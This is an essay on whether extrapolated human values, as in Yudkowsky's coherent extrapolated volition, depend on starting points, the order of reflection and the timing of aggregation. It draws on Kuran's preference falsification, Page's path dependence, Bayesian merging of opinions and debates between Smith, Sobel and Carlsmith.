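# Hysteresis and Order Effects in Extrapolated Human Values

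## Extrapolating a group's values and the three ways the result can vary

What people ask for is often a poor guide to what they would want with better information or more time to think. Some proposals in moral philosophy and the design of artificial intelligence (AI) are therefore based on what people would value after more knowledge, reflection and interaction. Working this out is called extrapolation.

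Extrapolating one person's values is mostly a problem of prediction. Extrapolating a group's values is harder because its members also change one another's minds. Their final views may depend on where they started, who influenced whom first, and whether the procedure combines their views before or after they reflect. An extrapolation procedure fully specifies the starting state, the sequence, the rules for how people interact, and the stopping point. Two designers could make these choices differently, each with decent reasons, and get different answers about the same people. The concern is that the answer would then be an artifact, explained by the procedure's design rather than by the people.

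### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI so capable that its goal would shape humanity's future. A fixed list of moral principles would lock in the mistakes of whoever wrote it. He instead proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI works out what humanity would wish for under better conditions and acts on the wishes that people would then share.

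In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, since Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal extends this idea to people who know more, think faster, are closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Being closer to the person he wishes he were would, for example, remove Fred's wish to kill a neighbor if it came from a hatred he disowns.

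Yudkowsky explains that last clause by saying that the model should not predict the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. People live among others, so a solitary extrapolation would be less accurate. He also thought that social life helps make people kinder, and he wanted the extrapolation to capture that. But humanity's extrapolated wishes might exclude some social forces as not worth modeling, and his example is the search for the most appealing trash television. The proposal itself therefore involves choosing which kinds of social influence to include.

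The machine then looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many extrapolated people, with no strong disagreement to counter it. This is a form of aggregation, the combining of many people's values or judgments into one collective verdict. It takes into account how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives an example in which nearly everyone, once extrapolated, wants not to be turned into paperclips, but people still disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

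### Preference falsification

Research on preference falsification suggests that interaction matters too much to be added as a small correction after extrapolating each person separately. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran, whose definitions Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes. A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, a public preference is what that person actually conveys to others, and falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) lists the usual motives as fear of disapproval, sanctions and other bad consequences of speaking openly.

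Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of revolutions on this gap. Each person has a private preference x between 0 (the government's program) and 1 (the opposition's), and chooses a public preference y to maximize

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the reputational payoff from publicly taking a given side, and it grows with the number of people already there. N is the payoff from integrity, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves out what the person would gain from a change of regime, because one person's support barely affects the odds of one. The choice therefore depends on how many others the person expects to side with the opposition. When everyone's expectations are correct, nobody has a reason to switch, and society is in an equilibrium, a state that persists because each person's behavior or view fits what the others do or think.

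The same private preferences can produce more than one equilibrium. In one of Kuran's worked cases, public support for the opposition is stable at both zero and 100 percent, with a tipping point at 20 percent. If people expect less than 20 percent support, it falls to zero. If a minor event pushes the expectation above 20 percent, those most hostile to the government declare their support first, which makes it safer for the next most hostile, and so on until everyone has switched, though nobody's private preferences have changed. The outcome also depends on the previous equilibrium, because people base their first guess on it. In another of Kuran's cases, conditions turn sharply in the opposition's favor and full support would be stable, yet public support rises from zero and settles at only 5 percent.

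Kuran's historical cases fit this picture. A CIA study of September 1977 called Iran an island of stability, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, privately doubted that the Shah would fall. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Kuran picked revolutions that had surprised everyone.

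One reply is that an extrapolating machine would not need to rely on what people say in public. Yudkowsky imagines that it might have a complete readout of each person's brain, and Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, so the machine could read them directly.

But private views may also change. In *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, Kuran (1993) argued that when people hide what they believe, public discussion grows poorer, and their private understanding suffers too because they learn much of what they know from public discussion. Beliefs that nobody dares to voice can disappear from a society. Kuran's explanation is that people judge many things by what others appear to believe, and tend not to think about matters that earlier generations treated as settled. A brain scan of someone raised in such a society would show a sincere belief that was still a product of what other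 people had been willing to say.

Researchers disagree about how common preference falsification is. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), a study of authoritarian rule, cites recent evidence that people in autocracies may hide their preferences less than researchers commonly assume. If so, polls in those countries would be more reliable than assumed. This is less reassuring for extrapolating values, because people who had privately come to accept the official view would also show little falsification.

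### Three questions about the procedure

If people's views depend on one another in these ways, a designer has to ask whether the output depends on the equilibrium the group is in when extrapolation begins. A model of Iranians that started from public opinion in 1977 would contain largely the same people as one that started from public opinion in early 1979. More knowledge and longer discussion might lead both models to the same views, or might leave each near where it started. Threshold models, in which each person joins a movement once enough others have, are one way to study this.

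The designer also has to consider sequence, because in any model of people reflecting together, they read arguments and speak in some order. An order effect is a difference in the result caused only by the sequence in which the same inputs arrive or the same people act.

The remaining question is whether extrapolation comes before or after aggregation. One could extrapolate each person's values and then combine the results, or combine people's present views into a collective verdict and then ask what a single mind holding that verdict would conclude on reflection. The everyday counterpart is whether a group votes before or after it has reasoned. Two operations commute if doing them in either order gives the same result. Doubling a number and adding 3 to it do not commute, since starting from 5, doubling first gives 13 and adding first gives 16.

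CEV is a mixed case on this last question. The people in Yudkowsky's extrapolation influence one another as they grow up together, so some combining happens before the machine weighs their wishes. If one order of evaluation produced nothing coherent, Yudkowsky thought it acceptable, though dangerous, to try another, provided that the designers searched only a few options and looked only for coherence. He called it "gerrymandering" to try many procedures in search of a result they liked. He was concerned about the temptation facing designers, but that temptation exists only if different procedures can give different results.

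### How history can matter

Path dependence is the general term for results that depend on history. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that scholars used the term so loosely that it meant little more than "history matters", and set out to distinguish the kinds of dependence the term covered.

In the simplest kind, the next result depends only on the present state. If two parties take turns at the top of the ballot, you need to know only who was there last time to know who comes next. In other processes, the next result depends on which events have occurred, but not on their order. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". In a third kind, the order also matters. Page's example is a jury whose members announce their opinions one by one. A juror who gives more weight to whoever spoke first responds to the order of the earlier opinions, whereas one who considers only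 how many others have said "guilty" responds to the set. Page uses "path dependence" only for cases where order matters, which is narrower than the general sense used above.

He draws another line between single outcomes and the long run. In early Stuart England, on one account that Page cites, local men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat at any moment depended on who had held it before, but over time each eligible man served about equally often. History affected the outcomes and left the long-run distribution, which is what Page means by an equilibrium, untouched. (In Kuran's model the word means a resting point of public opinion. The shared idea is a pattern that persists.)

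Page illustrates these distinctions with urns that each start with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds more balls according to a rule.

| Urn | Rule after each draw | What matters about past draws | Long-run share of maroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polya process | Add one ball of the color drawn | How many of each color | Can settle at any value |
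| Balancing process | Add one ball of the other color | How many of each color | Always one half |
| Burden of history process | Add balls so that earlier draws keep more weight | The order of colors | Depends on the order |

In the burden of history process, the first draw eventually determines the color of about half the balls in the urn, the second about a quarter, and so on. If the first two draws are maroon then brown, the long-run share of maroon lies between 50 and 75 percent, but if the same two colors are drawn in the opposite order, it lies between 25 and 50 percent.

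Page uses the Ergodic Theorem to identify conditions under which history has no long-run effect. If a finite number of states captures everything relevant to what happens next, the rules for moving between states never change, and every state can eventually lead to every other, then the process has exactly one long-run distribution of outcomes, wherever it began. History can matter in the long run only if at least one of these conditions fails.

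CEV's rules of motion are not fixed, because Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to be able to rewrite itself as extrapolated people came to prefer different rules. Convergence therefore needs a separate argument, though the changing rules do not prove that there are several endpoints. The balancing urn has no finite set of states, because it keeps growing, yet its proportions always tend to one half.

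Hysteresis is dependence of the present state on past conditions, so a change outlasts its cause. An example would be a false rumor that raised expected support past Kuran's 20 percent tipping point, if people kept backing the opposition after learning that the rumor was false. The past matters here through the state it left behind, so nobody needs to know the sequence of events that led there. An order effect, by contrast, is Page's strict kind of path dependence. It may alter one outcome and then fade, or it may change the long-run outcome, as in the burden of history urn.

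A group can show hysteresis without showing an order effect. Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis*, simulated 100,000 agents, each with a public yes-or-no opinion and a private one. At each step, one agent meets a small random panel and learns only its members' public opinions. A unanimous panel can change the agent's public opinion, but it can change the private opinion only if the agent's public opinion already matches the panel's. Occasionally the agent ignores the panel, and its private opinion may then flip at random. Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron added the condition on private change so that social pressure could not create a gap between an agent's private and public opinions, and this was enough to produce hysteresis. Whether agents updated their public or private opinion first within each step did not affect the final shares of public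 and private "yes", although it did change the mix of sincere and insincere agents. The study tested only this narrow kind of order, since the model picks at random which agent goes next.

The same model shows why the specification should include the stopping point. Because agents sometimes flip at random, any finite population could in principle move from any arrangement to any other, and by the Ergodic Theorem the influence of the starting point would eventually fade. With 100,000 agents, this could take an extremely long time. Page argues that when there are very many states, equilibrium can take so long to reach that it is meaningless as a prediction. An extrapolation that stops after any practical amount of simulated discussion may therefore still depend on its starting point, even where the theorem applies.

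Page also warns against confusing sensitivity to initial conditions with early path dependence. A deterministic system is sensitive to initial conditions when it magnifies tiny differences in its starting state. In early path dependence, chance events near the start change the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them. Restarting an extrapolation from a slightly different state tests for sensitivity, and rerunning it from the same state with different random events tests for early path dependence.

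### One output and one answer

Someone may be unsure what a group's extrapolated values are either because nobody has worked out the answer or because there is no single answer.

A page on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, takes the former view of the individual case. It identifies what is right for a given person at a given moment with a fixed "logical constant", the result of running the extrapolation process on that person. Nobody can run the process, so everyone is uncertain about the constant, as they would be about the result of a sum too long to finish. The page compares extrapolation to counting the apples on a table, where a definite function takes the table as input and returns six.

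But you get six apples whether you count them from the left or the right, singly or in pairs. It is unclear whether extrapolation also gives the same result however it is done. There is one constant only if "the extrapolation process" refers to a single process, or if all the processes it could refer to give the same result.

A program with fixed settings always returns the same output, so getting a single output is no evidence that the people it modeled had one set of extrapolated values. Suppose that a computer simulates the Polya urn, taking its random draws from a fixed seed, and the share of maroon settles at 63 percent. It will settle there on every run with that seed, but another seed might give 80 percent, so 63 percent is not a fixed property of the urn. The balancing urn settles at one half with every seed, so that result does reflect the urn itself.

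Yudkowsky saw part of this, and joked about rolling dice to choose the random seeds. He wrote that because of quantum uncertainty "no definite answer may exist even in principle", and that the machine should extrapolate a range of possibilities. He used the word "spread" for unpredictability due to either ignorance or genuine chance.

Extrapolated values are determinate on a question if every admissible procedure gives the same answer to it. A procedure is admissible if there is no good reason to rule it out. Some are easy to rule out, such as the one Yudkowsky imagines that replaces a person, Fred, with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. The Alignment Forum page also excludes persuasion by moving patterns that effectively hack a human brain. Other exclusions will be contested, and they affect how many questions are determinate. If only one procedure is admissible and it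 leaves nothing to chance, every question it answers is determinate, but if nearly any procedure is admissible, almost no questions are. The answers that all admissible procedures agree on form the robust core.

Determinacy also differs from coherence in CEV, which is agreement among people within one run of a procedure. Determinacy is agreement across runs and across procedures. Arbital's advice for incoherent results is to leave alone the matters on which extrapolated people disagree, and to rethink the procedure if they disagree about everything. Neither remedy would catch a group that agrees strongly in every run, but on different things in different runs. Kuran's model shows how that could happen. Its two stable states are unanimous support for the government and for the opposition. If private beliefs followed public ones, as Kuran later argued they can, an extrapolation begun in either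 state could produce near-total agreement, and nothing in the result would indicate that the other state had been possible.

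## The view that enough reflection makes the differences disappear

The two unanimous societies in Kuran's model contain people with the same private preferences. Someone hopeful about extrapolation could reply that better conditions would remove this sort of difference between the societies. People there back the government because they are afraid and cannot see how many of their neighbors secretly agree with them. If they learned the truth, lost their fear and had time to think, both societies should arrive at the same views. More generally, people who expect convergence attribute path dependence to ignorance, haste or bias, so they expect an extrapolation procedure that removed all three to give the same answer wherever it began.

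Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how good the long-run future is likely to be, presents the case for this view before rejecting most of it. The argument is that much moral disagreement is about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit when shown them. Advanced AI could correct both kinds of error, and might find arguments that no human has thought of. The essay cites Nick Bostrom's comparison of the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. Each person could also run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods, each covering millions of years. If these all reached the same conclusions, that would be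 good evidence that the person's extrapolated values were determinate.

### Smith's convergence claim

The boldest version of this view is the philosopher Michael Smith's claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational people would have the same desires. Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) explains that a fully rational person, on this account, has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief and deliberates correctly, which includes using enough imagination when considering the options. Smith added that the person is not depressed or apathetic, and wants their desires to form a coherent and justified whole. The claim is interesting because none of these conditions requires the person to reach a particular conclusion, whereas a definition of rationality that required agreement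 would guarantee convergence.

Smith's kind of convergence leaves room for tastes. He treats a preference for beer or wine as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel contrasts tastes with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Sobel argues that Smith is right only if rational people would agree on which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as dressing fashionably.

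The distinction between preferences and ideals matters when extrapolating a group's values. If one run left people preferring beer and another left them preferring wine, the difference would do little harm, since both results could support letting people drink what they like. But if one run left them with an ideal of equality and another with an ideal of honor, the results would conflict about how everyone should live.

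Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reviewed his reasons. When people change their minds about what is desirable, their desires should change too, because it is incoherent to judge something desirable and not want it. So arguments that made people's moral beliefs converge would make their desires converge too. In 1994 he expected this to happen more as religious influence declined and people became better at critical thinking. He also argued from history that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's have ended, partly through argument.

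Sobel replied that much of this agreement had other causes. Some winning arguments contained errors, or won because the speaker was persuasive. Some people who might have objected were unable to. Others already shared a moral vocabulary and an upbringing with the people they argued against. Supporting Smith's claim would require historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

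Forethought gives an example of the opposite, the Mormon Church's reversal on polygamy. The Church once endorsed the practice, but in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began with coercion, much as in Kuran's account of private beliefs following public ones. The essay also suggests that the spread of liberal values could be a single wave that might have gone differently. For example, modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China.

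Smith now accepts that his 1994 argument failed, for a different reason. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, playing on the names of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them, so Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them had gone wrong without already knowing which premises deserve belief. He could not assume that ideal reasoners would agree on those premises, because he was trying to prove that they would. He had once blamed lasting disagreement on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he found that he could not define either without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share. Anyone who wants idealization to remove bias has the same difficulty. Fear of the police is easy to recognize as a distortion, but whether favoring your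 own family is a bias is itself a moral question.

Smith now defends a more limited convergence, with a different argument. He argues that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success, as parasites are better or worse at living off a host. Agents are better or worse at knowing the world and satisfying their desires in it. The best agents reliably do what they have reason to do across a wide range of circumstances, which they couldn't do if their earlier selves or other people interfered with them. He concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities that acting requires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Beyond that, ideal agents can want different things and live in different ways. Even the shared reasons are vague, and Smith expects that people will need to agree on social rules to settle how much each one counts.

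In this version, an ideal agent has the shared desires by definition, and people who lack them might not acquire them by reflecting. An extrapolation procedure that adopted Smith's standard would produce those desires whatever values people started with, but a critic could ask whether the procedure had found the desires in people or added them.

Extrapolating humanity's values also requires less agreement than Smith wanted in 1994. He was defending the objectivity of morality, so he needed all possible rational beings to converge. He thought that if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be arbitrary, because people could have wanted something else. A designer of CEV could accept that arbitrariness. It would be enough for actual people to reach the same result from every reasonable starting point and in every reasonable order, because the result would then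 be a fact about them.

### How reflection can forget where it began

A small calculation shows what would have to happen. Suppose that a person's view on some question is a number from 0 to 100, and that each round of reflection halves its distance to 60. After n rounds the view is

x_n = 60 + (x_0 − 60) / 2^n,

where x_0 is the starting view. A run that begins at 0 moves to 30, then 45, then 52.5. A run that begins at 100 moves to 80, then 70, then 65. After ten rounds they have reached about 59.94 and 60.04, so the original gap of 100 is down to about 0.1. Ten more rounds would cut it to about 0.0001.

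Reflection makes the differences disappear only if it moves everyone's views toward the same point, a single attractor. Suppose instead that views are points on a scale, and that each round of reflection halves the distance to 20 for anyone below 50 and the distance to 80 for anyone above it. After ten rounds, runs that began at 49 and 51 are near 20 and 80, so a gap of 2 has grown to almost 60. Someone watching only one of the runs would see the steps shrink and might take this as a sign of convergence.

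The gap must also shrink to zero, and it can get smaller every round without doing so. If reflection removes a quarter of the gap in the first round, a ninth of what remains in the second, a sixteenth of what remains in the third and so on, runs that begin 100 apart never come closer than 50. People whose views harden as they reflect might behave like this.

Even when the result of reflection does not depend on the starting point, it can still depend on the order of the rounds. Suppose the person reads arguments for different sides, so that some rounds halve the distance to 60 and others halve the distance to 40. Ten rounds of the first kind followed by ten of the second end near 40 from any starting point, and the reverse sequence ends near 60.

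Forethought doubts that moral reflection reduces the differences between people's values. Two people who set off from the same spot with headings five degrees apart will be less than a meter from each other after ten meters, but almost nine miles from each other after 100 miles. People may likewise agree today only because they have reflected so little. They agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal. With better technology they could pursue their ultimate goals directly, and a life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

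The essay also points to "free parameters", the choices that a moral view leaves open. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If there is no moral truth independent of people's attitudes, Forethought sees little reason to expect them to make the same choices. The idealizing process has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give initial intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far people are willing to move from their present views. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this doubt about idealization further.

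Forethought considers three scenarios: almost nobody converges; humans generally converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs; or a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. It finds the second scenario less plausible than the others, because shared human preferences seem too weak to determine so many settings. Anything strong enough to make humans converge, such as much better arguments for one view, would probably also work on aliens and AIs.

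This is awkward for CEV, which relies most obviously on convergence among humans. But Forethought's standard for agreement is much higher than CEV needs. Forethought's standard requires people to agree on which futures would achieve most of the value available, whereas Yudkowsky's machine could act on the few wishes they share and leave the rest to them. The walking comparison also assumes that nothing steers the walkers. In the halving model, they could start at opposite ends of the scale and still meet. The main dispute is over whether anything in moral reflection corresponds to the 60 in that model.

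### Agreement through shared evidence

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which people's beliefs do converge. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, explains that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will come to agree, given enough common data.

Suppose that Ann and Bob watch the same endless series of observations. Ann begins with probabilities P for everything that might happen, and Bob begins with probabilities Q. Both update by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. After n observations, the distance between them is

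d_n = the largest value of |P_n(A) − Q_n(A)| over all events A,

where P_n and Q_n are their updated probabilities. If d_n is 0.02, they differ by at most two percentage points on any event.

Nielsen and Stewart give the conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Ann and Bob must share their evidence, which must keep accumulating and eventually settle every question at issue. Ann's probabilities must also be "absolutely continuous" with respect to Bob's, which means that whenever Bob gives something probability zero, Ann does too. Ann will then assign probability 1 to d_n shrinking to zero. If the same condition holds in the other direction, Bob will too.

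QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates this with coin flips. A skeptic starts out expecting heads 11 percent of the time and an optimist 89 percent, but both spread some probability over every possible bias. The coin lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, while d_n, which compares their forecasts for the entire future, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. A different theorem guarantees merging here, because the coin has one fixed bias. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does apply to 80 further runs, in which the skeptic's own starting probabilities determined the coin's bias, but it doesn't limit how long merging takes. After 2,000 flips, d_n was below 0.30 in only 68 percent of those runs. The slowest runs had coins that almost never landed heads, a possibility to which the optimist had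 given very little probability.

If one person is certain from the start that the bias is 30 percent and the other is certain that it is 75 percent, their opinions never merge. Their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 percentage points apart, and d_n stays at 1.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, and that the condition assumes a lot of agreement from the start. They also show that shared evidence can drive rational people apart. In a concrete version of one of their examples, Ann gives a bill a 10 percent chance of passing and Bob gives it 90 percent. Both regard a certain coin as fair and unrelated to the bill. Both therefore see a 50 percent chance that either the bill passes and the coin lands heads, or the bill fails and the coin lands tails. After they see the coin land heads, Ann's estimate drops to 10 percent and Bob's rises to 90.

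This is only one observation, and more evidence could still bring them together. The absolute continuity condition is a more serious obstacle for extrapolation. Suppose people raised in one of Kuran's silenced societies effectively gave the unspoken beliefs zero probability, while people raised elsewhere took them seriously. The theorem would then not guarantee that the second group could expect its opinions to merge with those of the first.

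### Applying the theorem to values

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem brings together only the probabilities that Ann and Bob assign to events. People can agree on those and still want different things. Ann and Bob might both come to believe that a policy will raise average income by 5 percent and widen the gap between rich and poor. Ann could favor it while Bob opposes it because he values equality for its own sake, and more data on incomes need not change that. Evidence can change what people want as a means to something else, so correcting factual errors removes some moral disagreements but not others.

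Extending the result to basic values requires further premises. One approach is to model people as learning about an unknown value parameter by Bayesian updating, as Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot did in the 1970s (cited in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni 2025). For the theorem to apply, Ann and Bob would have to be learning about the same parameter from the same evidence, and the evidence would have to settle it eventually. Ann would also have to rule out every possibility that Bob ruled out. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might accept all this. But if each person has their own parameter, Ann could learn that hers is 30 and Bob that his is 75, and they would still disagree.

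London and Mohseni model reflection on values as drawing finer distinctions among options. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want even though their values have not moved any closer together.

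### Agreement among people and independence of the start

Lecture notes from MIT (2022) describe a model that DeGroot introduced in 1974 of how people in a network influence one another. In each period, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbors' opinions, and the weights never change. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly, and opinions do not cycle endlessly, the group reaches a consensus.

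Suppose two people give equal weight to their own and each other's opinions. If they begin at 0 and 10, both move to 5 and stay there. If they begin at 0 and 20, both move to 10. Each pair agrees, but the number they agree on depends entirely on where they started. In the halving example, reflection moves everyone toward 60, whereas here people move only toward one another, so any number can be an endpoint. This can happen even when nobody is afraid or mistaken about the facts.

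The weights matter as well. Suppose that Ann gives 90 percent of the weight to her own opinion and 10 percent to Bob's, while Bob weights both equally. The gap between them shrinks by 60 percent each round. But the quantity

(5/6) × Ann's opinion + (1/6) × Bob's opinion

stays the same throughout, and both of them end up at that value. If Ann starts at 0 and Bob at 10, they agree on about 1.7. If they swap starting opinions, they agree on about 8.3. In larger networks, people have more influence on the consensus when influential people listen to them. A designer who sets the weights in a simulated discussion therefore helps to set its verdict.

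Mudekereza (2025), in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, studied DeGroot learning in networks that evolve at random and found that the initial social structure still matters. The changes can help sparse networks reach consensus, but they can slow learning and cause lasting disagreement in well-connected ones.

People's final views can also be independent of where they start without agreeing. If each round of reflection halves Ann's distance to 30 and Bob's distance to 75, Ann ends up at 30 and Bob at 75 wherever they start, so they still disagree. Anyone who expects reflection to make all differences disappear needs both independence from the starting point and agreement. Someone who only wants the output to be a fact about people can accept disagreement, but not a verdict that changes with the starting point. Researchers can look for such changes in real people through experiments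 with parallel groups.

### Regular and chaotic reflection

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, distinguishes "regular" from "chaotic" reflection. Regular reflection resolves uncertainty about values much as Bayesian updating resolves uncertainty about facts, so it converges to the same result whatever path it takes. Order doesn't affect Bayesian updating because, as Nielsen and Stewart note, learning any finite series of facts amounts to learning one combined fact. Someone who learns that it rained and then that the match was canceled ends up with the same probabilities as someone who learns these facts in the reverse order.

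In chaotic reflection, people have many rules, including rules about how to change their rules. They find some of these unsatisfactory and try to turn them into something coherent, and the result can depend on which rule they apply first. Suppose that a woman raised in a strict religious tradition holds two rules about rules. One is to drop any rule that she accepts only on authority. The other is to drop any rule that would weaken the tradition. She accepts the rule protecting tradition only on authority, and the rule against authority would weaken the tradition, so each tells her to drop the other. If she applies the rule against authority first, only that rule survives. If she starts with the rule protecting tradition, she keeps that one instead. ("Chaotic" does not mean here that tiny differences grow without limit, since she has only two possible endpoints.)

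The commenter who drew the distinction argued that even if reflection eventually becomes regular, its first steps will certainly be chaotic. How much this matters depends on what the early steps change. If they only move a person's view from 20 to 70, later rounds that halve the distance to 60 will erase the difference. But if they change the person's rules for reflecting, they may move the attractor, in which case more reflection will take people toward different endpoints.

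Someone replying in the same discussion questioned why anyone should stay loyal to the values a chaotic process had left them with. People who came to understand reflection better might reinterpret or abandon the commitments they had made along the way. That could restore convergence if people with different early stages reached the same understanding and judged their old commitments by the same standard. But the woman who kept the rule protecting her tradition may not think that anything needs correcting.

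## The view that the procedure creates the answer

Nothing about the woman with two rules about rules seems to make either of her possible endpoints the right one. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives reasons to think that much of human reflection may be like this. If so, an extrapolation procedure partly creates the values it seems to discover.

Carlsmith was examining a theory he calls idealizing subjectivism, which had been his own best guess about what value is. On this theory, something is valuable relative to you if, and because, an idealized version of you would value it. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could also say that a perfectly informed person would want what is good, since such a person would see that it was good. An idealizing subjectivist thinks the idealized person's wanting something makes it good for you, so there is no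 earlier fact about its goodness for that person to see.

Simple cases give the theory much of its appeal. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of no longer wanting to drink from a glass once you learn that it contains poison. As with Fred and the diamond, information corrects a mistake about how to get something you already want. Carlsmith suspects that idealization seems more straightforward than it is because people have cases like these in mind. But idealization is mainly meant to produce a coherent set of values from a person's conflicting desires, habits and principles.

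He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. You could make Clippy far better informed and check the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed, but you would hardly need to idealize Clippy, because you could read its goal directly. Humans have no such slot, so nobody can check whether the procedure has preserved a person's values, and according to the theory those values are whatever the procedure produces.

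### The same books in a different order

Suppose that idealizing you means giving you all the relevant information. You would get it by reading books and having experiences in some order, and even ten experiences have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Carlsmith thinks that you might reach very different values depending on which came first, even if you always went through all of them. Much of ordinary life seems to work this way. In Carlsmith's example, you happen to meet a young doctor called Suzy and follow her to Delaware, where she will be training. Her enthusiasm for Stoic philosophy and cryptocurrency then leads you to Seneca's books and to libertarian friends.

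The story about Suzy is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who moves to Delaware misses whatever would have happened elsewhere. The two possible lives therefore differ in content as well as order. Carlsmith says only that this kind of contingency might persist under more ideal conditions. Experiments on order can test the idea on a small scale.

Carlsmith has a separate reason to doubt that full information would settle everything. He draws on David Hume's point that facts about the world don't tell you what to want for its own sake. If that is true of the incomplete knowledge you have now, it also applies to complete knowledge. Suppose you are torn between loyalty to a friend who cheated in an exam and fairness to the other students. You could learn exactly what would happen to everyone if you reported the friend, and still not know whether loyalty or fairness mattered more.

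The two arguments support each other. When the facts don't settle a conflict, something else has to, and an obvious candidate is whatever the person encountered first. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Another fully informed version of the same person could remain secular, and neither would have made a mistake.

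### Nothing for the procedure to track

A designer who tries to avoid this by using the best way of reflecting needs a standard for which way is best. In physics or arithmetic, a good method is one that tends to reach the right answer. Idealizing subjectivists can't use that standard, because they think there is no right answer about value until the procedure has produced one.

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The result depends on how much weight they give simplicity relative to intuitions, which is one of the free parameters that Forethought listed. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that people could borrow standards that work in fields where answers can be right or wrong, so if simple theories tend to be true in science, people should favor simple theories in ethics too. Carlsmith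 questions this because scientists favor simplicity as a way to find the truth, and if the procedure creates the answer, ethics has no independent truth to find.

Longer reflection doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone tells Carlsmith that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He would ask why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. He also considers letting people's own preferences select the procedure, but people may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value.

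David Enoch raised a related objection in 2005, which Sobel set out to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Enoch's example is a watch. You charge its batteries because you want it to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and you would have no reason to charge the batteries. Similarly, if people's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires first. Enoch suspected that subjectivists idealize desires only to get answers they already find plausible.

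Sobel replied that idealization tracks what the options are like. If you want a job because you imagine it is exciting, but it is dull, your desire isn't really for that job. Correcting your picture of the job requires no prior fact about which job is good for you. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavors, makes sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and varies the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. The tester can do all this without knowing or caring which flavor the taster will prefer.

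This is a good answer to Enoch, and it lets designers reject some procedures without looking at their results. It is a weaker answer to Carlsmith, because someone who knows exactly what it is like to be loyal and to be fair may still be torn between loyalty and fairness.

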